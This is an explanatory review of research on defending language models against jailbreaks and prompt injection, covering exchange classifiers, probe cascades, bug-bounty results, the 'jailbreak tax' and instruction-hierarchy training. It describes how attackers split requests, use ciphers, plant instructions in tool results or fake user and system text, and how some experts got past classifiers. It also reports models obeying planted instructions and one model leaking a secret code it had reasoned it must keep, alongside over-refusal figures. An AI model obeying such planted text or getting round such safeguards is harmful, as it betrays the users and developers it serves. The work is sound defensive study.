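If the model combines the parts without writing them out, the exchange classifier still has to infer how they fit together. It also judges only one exchange, so it can't detect a task that an attacker has split across sessions.

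The researchers' existing input classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, also worked well on whole exchanges, so they did not need a new training method.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities and two

Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs by paying people to attack them. Participants sought answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Automated graders scored each answer by the details it contained. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if, on at least six of the questions, its answers scored at least half as high as an unprotected model's.

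Participants found 13 of these vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The rates per thousand queries are

13 ÷ 695 = 0.0187

2 ÷ 226 = 0.0088

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half the older design's, but both counts are small. Exact Poisson intervals give the range of expected counts that could plausibly produce the observed ones. At 95% confidence, the range is 6.9 to 22.2 for the older design's count of 13 and 0.24 to 7.2 for the exchange classifier's count of two. Per 1,000 queries, these ranges are 0.0100 to 0.0320 for the older design and 0.0011 to 0.0320 for the exchange classifier.

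The second interval covers nearly all of the first, so these data do not establish that the exchange classifier is more robust. Two rates can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap a little, but a direct comparison leads to the same conclusion. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the queries, so if the two designs were equally robust, it would have had two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time.

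The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the Poisson calculation assumes that people find vulnerabilities independently. A participant who finds one weakness may submit several attacks that exploit it.

The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the older design and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues argue that this matters little because robustness depends mostly on the classifier. The old output classifier was also smaller than the exchange classifier, so some of the improvement could come from having a more capable model check the responses rather than from showing it the input as well.

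The exchange classifier also did better against the most serious attacks. Four of the 13 attacks on the older design produced answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work as reported by the participants. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

### A cheap first stage

The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run than the older pair. The researchers reduced this with a cascade, in which a small classifier checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one. Only the larger classifier can block a response.

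The small classifier can therefore raise many false alarms without causing refusals, since each one costs only some extra computing. Its misses are more serious because the larger classifier never receives those exchanges:

share of attacks caught = share the first stage flags × share of those the second stage blocks

If the first stage flagged 98% of attacks and the second blocked 95% of those, the system would block about 93% of all attacks. Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10% of all traffic to the second stage.

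This system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, although a newer second-stage classifier and more efficient software alone accounted for a threefold saving. The first stage was about a third the size of the second, but it had to process everything, so it used about 77% of the remaining compute. Saving much more required a more efficient first stage.

### Reading the model's own activations

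They used a linear probe, a very simple classifier that takes the guarded model's internal activations as input. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that such probes could match a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model.

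For each token t, the probe estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful:

p(harmful) = σ(w · ψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ is a long list of numbers, the activations at that token from every layer of the model. The probe multiplies each number by a weight in w, sums the results and adds a constant b, which gives a raw score. The function σ converts this score into a probability. Training finds good values for w and b.

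A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless text. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the raw scores over the latest M tokens:

average scoreₜ = (1/M) × Σ (w · ψₜ₋ₖ + b), for k from 0 to M − 1

With this smoothing, the probe raises an alarm only if signs of harm persist over several tokens. The best window was about 16 tokens. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 8, the probe without smoothing would give a probability of harm above 99.9% at that one token. The average score is −3.25, which corresponds to about 4%. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

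Another problem is that the training labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to judge them as they develop. A harmful exchange may begin with a long harmless passage, as many assembled requests do. If training treated every token equally, it would penalise the probe for correctly classifying that passage as harmless. The researchers instead gave each token a weight proportional to

exp(average scoreₜ / τ)

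where τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Training then concentrates on the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. It also penalises a confident false alarm heavily, which is useful because one alarm can end a response.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe did almost as well as the larger classifier in the cascade and better than the smaller one. Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than using either alone. The probe and the larger classifier made less similar errors than the two conventional classifiers did, probably because the probe uses the guarded model's activations instead of the text. However, the attackers did not know about the probe, so this test did not measure how well it would resist attacks designed to fool it. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

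*Trojan-Speak* (2026) found that probes detected disguised harmful content reliably only when the guarded model could understand it. A model that cannot understand a request is unlikely to give a useful answer, which makes this weakness less serious.

### The final system

In the final system, a probe checks every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision then depends on both:

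final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The system uses about one-fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

The table compares all four systems. Costs are relative to the older design, and intervals are exact 95% Poisson intervals for the number of vulnerabilities per thousand queries.

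| System | Vulnerabilities / queries | Rate per thousand (interval) | Cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 / 695,000 | 0.0187 (0.0100–0.0320) | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 / 226,000 | 0.0088 (0.0011–0.0320) | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 / 569,000 | 0.0088 (0.0029–0.0205) | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 / 198,000 | 0.0051 (0.0001–0.0281) | 3.5 | 0.050% |

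Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions. The interval is still wide and overlaps all the others.

The three systems that check whole exchanges had a combined eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If they were no more robust than the older design, a rate that low would occur only about 4.5% of the time. This is better evidence for the general approach than any single comparison, but the tests differed. For the two later systems, the researchers replaced half of the questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria.

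The savings in compute are much clearer than the gain in robustness. How much the refusal rate improved depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of queries. The final system also refused slightly more than the two systems before it. Its refusals probably affect mostly people who work in chemistry and biology.

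### Experts who broke the classifiers

No participant in the reward programme found an attack on the two-stage cascade that got answers to all eight questions. However, a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, though this took substantial effort and automated tools. The conference version of the paper presents this two-stage system as the production-grade defence.

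Participants found no universal jailbreaks in 1,736 hours of testing the final system, which therefore shows only that the system resisted those participants for that long. The result is still useful, because a defence that stops everyone except well-equipped experts stops most attackers.

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in February 2026, describes an automated attack that defeated Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its standard for a universal jailbreak. The attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added protections against it. The institute doubts that better classifiers alone would be enough and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

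Bugs in the surrounding software can also defeat a good classifier. In the original 2025 test, a bug let the model send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged its answer, which made one participant appear to have found a universal jailbreak.

### Safety margins and false alarms

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" in Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, which deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless. An attack that gets slightly past the threshold then reaches only low-risk material. Anthropic made the margin much larger for this model than for any earlier one.

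In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 at the time, but it thinks complete robustness is probably impossible for any model.

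The margin also affected biologists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives. Anthropic still blocked some research with both beneficial and harmful uses, including work in virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that Anthropic thought most of the original blocks provided too little protection to be worth keeping.

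For Fable 5.1, released in September, Anthropic reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch and no evidence of a critical jailbreak. The classifiers still blocked some harmless requests and were more likely to intervene than those on Claude Opus 5. In November, Anthropic again released a public model with cybersecurity and biology safeguards and a version of the same model for approved organisations (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

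### Whether a jailbreak spoils the answer

An attack that gets past a classifier may produce a poor answer, because the model also has to decode the request or disguise its response. Researchers call this loss of ability the jailbreak tax. If the tax were large and unavoidable, a classifier could provide some protection even against attacks that get past it, because those attacks would make the model less useful.

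Cunningham and colleagues measured how much Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, fell under two attacks that divide the request within the input and disguise the answer. The model normally scored 74.2%, but it scored 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Since guessing would give about 25%, the model kept roughly 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and half of it under the second.

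Four months later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, reached a different conclusion. They applied 28 jailbreaks to harmless questions from five tests, mostly on biology, and calculated

relative loss = 1 − (accuracy under the jailbreak ÷ normal accuracy)

Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. The table shows percentage accuracy on three of the tests, with the normal score before the slash and the average under the jailbreaks after it. WMDP Bio mainly tests knowledge, and CloningScenarios asks about multi-step laboratory procedures.

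| Model | GPQA Diamond | WMDP Bio | CloningScenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6 / 39.1 | 82.2 / 55.1 | 57.6 / 39.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2 / 56.6 | 86.4 / 77.8 | 66.7 / 48.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.3 / 68.5 | 88.5 / 82.4 | 75.8 / 62.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.9 / 70.9 | 88.7 / 83.5 | 75.8 / 62.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 92.4 / 87.3 | 89.9 / 87.8 | 97.0 / 73.2 |

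The studies' results differ partly because they tested different models. More capable models can decode disguised text that weaker ones can't, and decoding success correlated strongly with correct answers (r = 0.79). More capable models also start from higher accuracy, so even if a jailbreak lowers it, an attacker can still get better answers than an earlier model gives without a jailbreak. On GPQA Diamond, Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning scored higher under jailbreaks than Opus 4.5 did without them.

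The choice of attack matters at least as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same normal score on GPQA Diamond as Opus 4, but it averaged 56.6% under the 28 jailbreaks, well above both of Opus 4's results, so the two attacks on Opus 4 probably reduced performance more than most. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used some form of cipher. The losses they caused were large in weaker models and shrank gradually as the models improved. Role-play and other methods without ciphers lowered scores by less than 10% on average for every model above Haiku 4.5. Jailbreaks that added more text also tended to cause larger losses (ρ = 0.69).

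The studies also differed in how they asked the questions. Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of prompting the model for each jailbreak and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might. Cunningham and colleagues describe only one prompting method, in which the model reasoned before choosing an answer.

Dividing a request may reduce the model's performance only slightly if the parts are in plain language, since the models that Fu and colleagues tested could reliably work out harmless aims from scattered fragments. The disguise probably caused most of Opus 4's drop, although Cunningham and colleagues did not test division and disguise separately.

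Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past current classifiers, so their average loss of ability is weak evidence about the attacks that do. Zhu and colleagues found that the automated attack from UK AISI could evade a deployed exchange classifier with almost no loss of ability on these tests. They therefore advise developers not to assume, when assessing a model's risks, that jailbreaks will make it less capable.

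The loss remained larger on tasks that required more reasoning. Across all models, it averaged 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio. For Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning, CloningScenarios accounted for two-thirds of the percentage points lost across the five tests. Judging from its scores, that test seems to have only 33 questions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on longer tasks. In a preliminary test, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training worked as a research agent on 30 open-ended biology tasks. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by an average of 40%. But the researchers had adapted methods designed for single questions, and the agent often abandoned the disguise partway through, at which point a monitor could have detected the attack. A jailbreak designed for agents might reduce performance less.

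## Training models to rank their sources of instruction

An instruction hierarchy ranks the context sources and determines which instruction the model should follow when two of them conflict, whereas a safety classifier judges the content of an exchange. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed training models to apply such a ranking. They thought that many prompt injections and jailbreaks worked because models often gave text from strangers the same priority as the developer's instructions.

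### The 2024 proposal

The system prompt ranks highest, followed by the user's messages and then by tool results, which include web pages and retrieved documents. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that is consistent with the higher ones. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot to speak Spanish, the chatbot should comply. If the customer tells it to sell a car for a dollar, it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it can't continue without following it.

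Wallace and colleagues used two kinds of example to teach a model to rank its sources of instruction. For compatible instructions, they split up a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and put the parts in different sources. The model learned to respond as if the whole request had been in the system prompt. For conflicting instructions, it learned to respond as if it had never received the lower-ranked one. The compatible examples train a model to assemble a request from several sources, an ability that attackers rely on when they split up a harmful request.

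In tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the training improved resistance to attacks by up to 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the training data contained no jailbreaks. Ranking probably doesn't explain this gain, because the researchers put the test jailbreaks in the system prompt, where no higher instruction could conflict with them. The model may have become more likely to refuse any text that looked like an attack. It also did worse on harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, which fits this explanation.

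### A conflict in a translated letter

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also from OpenAI, define the ranking mathematically. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions from source i, counting down from the highest rank. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response is in both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if none is

Suppose a system prompt tells a translation assistant to translate letters into Spanish. A user uploads a German letter and asks for an informal tone, but the letter contains a line near the end requesting the translation in French. The system prompt limits the model to Spanish, and the user's request limits it further to informal Spanish. A French translation falls outside these limits, so the model should disregard the instruction in the letter and translate that line into informal Spanish, like the rest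 of the text.

But the formula has a gap. If the line had asked for a closing sentence praising a hotel's restaurant, a response could satisfy all three sources, so under the formula the model would have to add the praise. Wallace and colleagues avoided this by training the model to ignore every instruction in a web page or tool result. McCauley and colleagues also assume that tool results provide information and have no authority of their own to give instructions. A higher-ranked source can still delegate authority, as when a system prompt requires an assistant to obey a tool that checks permissions, but a document gains no authority by claiming to contain an official decision.

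### Testing conflicts in 32 models

McCauley and colleagues released IH-Benchmark in July 2026. In 499 of its tests, a user's request conflicts with the system prompt. In another 1,824, the user sets an ordinary task and the conflicting instruction arrives in a tool result, such as an email or a product description. A further 365 tests are controls with no conflict. Nearly all the conflicting instructions are harmless in themselves, so the results are weak evidence of how well models refuse harmful requests.

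A model passes a test if it follows the higher-ranked requirement. Software checks for things like forbidden words and unauthorised tool calls, and GPT-5.6 Terra helps to judge about two-fifths of the tests. Its verdicts matched human labels on all 300 responses the researchers checked. A refusal can count as a pass, but in a sample of 10,000 passes from the tests with tool results, the model fully completed the user's task 79% of the time and largely completed it another 17%.

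The researchers tested 32 configurations, some of which used the same model with different reasoning settings, and ran each five times. The table shows the percentage of tests passed, with each type of requirement weighted equally.

| Model | System prompt against user | User against tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 95.6 | 93.0 |
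| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

GPT-5.4 had the best overall score (97.8%) and Qwen3 235B the worst (32.9%). The companies behind the leading models have since released newer ones. Most models did worse when the conflict came from a tool result. Grok 4.20, for example, defended the system prompt well but was still fairly easy to redirect through a tool.

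Resistance also depended on what the planted instruction asked for. On average, models resisted instructions to close other people's support tickets 94.0% of the time, but resisted instructions to change the language of the response, as in the letter, only 45.9% of the time. The two instructions have equally little authority, so the models seem to have judged an instruction partly by how much damage it could do. Safety training may have contributed to the higher rate.

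Adding a detailed warning about tool results to the system prompt raised the average score on those tests from 63.4% to 76.2%. Grok 4.20 improved from 31.0% to 88.9%, so it could evidently tell the sources apart but often did not act on the difference without the warning. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite started at almost the same score as Grok but reached only 35.2%.

### Conflicts in the conversation history

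IH-Benchmark has only one user message per task, so it does not cover conflicts with earlier turns. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested such conflicts, but on models that are now old. It ranks the conversation history below the user's latest message and above tool results.

In one task, the system prompt set formatting rules, and the researchers varied whether later turns conflicted with them. Six models scored an average of 79.6% when nothing in the conversation conflicted with the rules. The average fell to 68.9% when one part of the earlier exchange conflicted with them, and to 59.5% when both the user's earlier message and the assistant's reply did. The average fell to 17.7% when the user's latest message also asked for a different format.

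Earlier turns can therefore weaken a system prompt even if the latest message is compatible with it. The researchers had prepared the assistant's earlier replies, so this was in effect a harmless test of invented conversation history.

Zhang and colleagues also tried stating the ranking in the system prompt. This raised Llama 3.1 70B's average score in conflicts only from 14.0% to 17.1% and made GPT-4o worse on some tasks. The models were also more likely to follow the instruction with the stricter wording, regardless of its rank. Warnings worked better in IH-Benchmark, perhaps because many of the models it tested were newer and had more training on such conflicts.

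### Training against an attacker that adapts

IH-Challenge is a dataset for teaching models the ranking by reinforcement learning. Each task has a simple high-ranked rule, such as keeping a PIN secret or including a certain word, and a short program that checks the response. During training, an attacking model without safeguards writes a message that conflicts with the rule, tries it on the model in training and revises it based on the result. Because a program does the scoring, the model can't earn rewards by fooling a judge. Guo and colleagues left out jailbreaks because no simple program can decide whether an answer is harmful.

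The training raised GPT-5 mini's average score from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests of how it ranks instructions. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the model and let them refine their attempts. These attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it. In OpenAI's internal test, which plants instructions in tool results, the model resisted 44% of attacks before the training and 100% after it. Those attacks were fixed in advance. On a public test that includes similar attacks, the score rose only from 88% to 91%.

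Such training could also teach a model a shortcut, such as refusing whenever a password comes up. The dataset therefore includes harmless tasks that look forbidden, such as revealing a password that the system prompt describes as not confidential. With these tasks included, GPT-5 mini's score for avoiding over-refusal rose from 79% to 100% on similar tasks and fell from 91% to 90% on a separate test. Without them, the trained model's average score for avoiding over-refusal was 83.1% instead of 95.0%, and its helpfulness on sensitive requests was 61.3% instead of 77.3%.

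The full training still lowered some scores. The model's win rate against OpenAI's older o1 on chat questions fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of how well users would like its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) also uses programs to avoid unreliable judges. The programs carry out two conflicting text-editing instructions, which gives the model a pair of responses to learn from.

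### Where reasoning models go wrong

A model may follow the wrong instruction because it overlooked the right one, ranked the two incorrectly, or ranked them correctly in its reasoning but did not act on that ranking. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, sorted the failures of three reasoning models into these categories. They put up to eight ordinary exchanges between the system prompt and the conflicting message, then had a judge model read the reasoning behind each failure. They acknowledge that written reasoning may not accurately reflect what a model computes.

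In conflicts over formatting rules, more intervening conversation generally led to more failures. For Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 35B, a growing share of these failures came from overlooking the system prompt's instruction. In conflicts over secrets and access codes, Qwen3.6 failed mostly because it ranked the instructions incorrectly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures mostly involved reasoning correctly and then giving the wrong response. In one case, Claude recognized in its reasoning that the response must not contain a secret code, but then included the code when the user asked it to rewrite its instructions as pseudocode.

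A smaller test suggests that models often fail to apply knowledge they have. The system prompt told Gemma 4 to respond only in English, and the user later asked for French. The model still answered in English 61.7% of the time after one intervening exchange and never after eight. But when the researchers asked it whether the user's message conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, or whether its response had violated one, it almost always answered correctly. Fu and colleagues' models also did much better when told to check for harm.

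Kariyappa and Suh's fix makes this check a separate step, using the same model and no further training. An input monitor looks for conflicts while the model writes its response. If it finds one, the system discards the response, adds a warning and starts again. An output monitor reads the finished draft and has the model revise it if necessary. It can therefore also catch cases where the model made the correct decision but failed to carry it out. However, it increased Gemma 4's median response time on harmless requests by 48%, compared with 17% for the input monitor.

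The output monitor reduced failures on formatting rules by 81% to 99% across Gemma 4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Attackers who could revise their messages were harder to stop. The input monitor reduced their successful attacks by 56% on Gemma 4 and 45% on GPT-5.3, while the output monitor reduced them by 49% and 30%, respectively. Both monitors helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 less.

The input monitor had detected almost all of the attacks that still succeeded, so in those cases the model failed despite the warning. False alarms were rare on Gemma 4 but not on Claude Sonnet 4.6, where the output monitor wrongly reported a conflict in 20.8% of harmless requests from the security tests.

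### Ranking and combined sources

Ranking is most useful when an attack depends on a lower-ranked source overruling a higher-ranked one. For example, a user may try to replace the role that a company gave its assistant, or a web page may contain an instruction to forward someone's emails. But many jailbreaks, as Wallace and colleagues pointed out, target the model's safety training and often don't contradict any earlier instruction.

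If a company puts its safety policy in the system prompt, a harmful request conflicts with a higher-ranked rule. With such a policy in place, the IH-Challenge training reduced GPT-5 mini's unsafe responses from 6.6% to 0.7% with little effect on helpfulness. The test used sensitive conversations like those in ordinary use, not deliberately split-up requests.

If one user supplies all the parts of an assembled request, the parts have the same rank and need not contradict each other. A safety policy then helps only if the model combines the parts and recognises that the result violates the policy, and Fu and colleagues found that models often fail to do this. Work on ranking also offers little help when instructions of equal rank do conflict. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) exclude such conflicts from *Hierarchical Alignment* because they consider them relatively rare in practice. Guo and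 colleagues' output monitor gives priority to the later instruction, which does not stop a user who wrote both. Ranking does not help when an attacker divides a task among separate sessions.

A document can also weaken a refusal without giving any instructions, as the retrieval experiments showed, and then the model has no instruction to rank lower. Whether a text contains an instruction can also depend on the task. In an example from Kariyappa and Suh, someone outside a company emails to ask when a product will be released. If the user wants a summary of new emails, the question is just information to report. If the user wants the assistant to answer them, the question becomes a request for confidential details and conflicts with a rule in the system prompt. A model that ignored every request in an email could not answer emails for the user.

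Ranking also depends on accurate labels. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), training makes models give more weight to text with a privileged label, which makes a false label more useful to an attacker. GPT-5.4 did very well on IH-Benchmark's tests with tool results, yet in Edelman and colleagues' test it almost always obeyed text in tool results that impersonated the user. The tests used different disguises and perhaps different settings, but a high score on one does not guarantee resistance to the other. Training can help with some disguises. GPT-5 mini was better at resisting fake system messages inside lower-ranked text after IH-Challenge training.

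The low rank of the conversation history may not make false assistant turns less effective, because these invented answers influence the model mainly through their content.

An attacker who builds on a model directly may not need a false label, because they can write the system prompt. OpenAI now ranks its own instructions highest, followed by those of application developers and then users, which should limit what such an attacker can override. But in Guo and colleagues' tests on conversations from earlier attacks, training left the score for conflicts between OpenAI and the developer at 86%, while the scores for conflicts with users rose from 83% or 84% to 95%.

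### One layer among several

The researchers who develop these rankings do not present them as a complete defence. Wallace and colleagues expected applications to have other safeguards too, such as asking the user to approve certain actions. In Guo and colleagues' test with human attackers, adding an output monitor to the trained model reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 11.7% to 7.1%.

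That monitor checks whether a response follows the ranking, so it can miss a harmful answer that violates no instruction in the conversation. An exchange classifier catches more of these answers because it evaluates the content. The monitor was also a copy of the model it checked, so the two probably share some weaknesses.

Guo and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against the finished system. The attacker's success rate rose steadily as it learned, but the output monitor slowed the rise considerably. The same monitor had added little to the trained model's resistance to fixed attacks, so testing without an adaptive attacker can understate the value of an additional layer.
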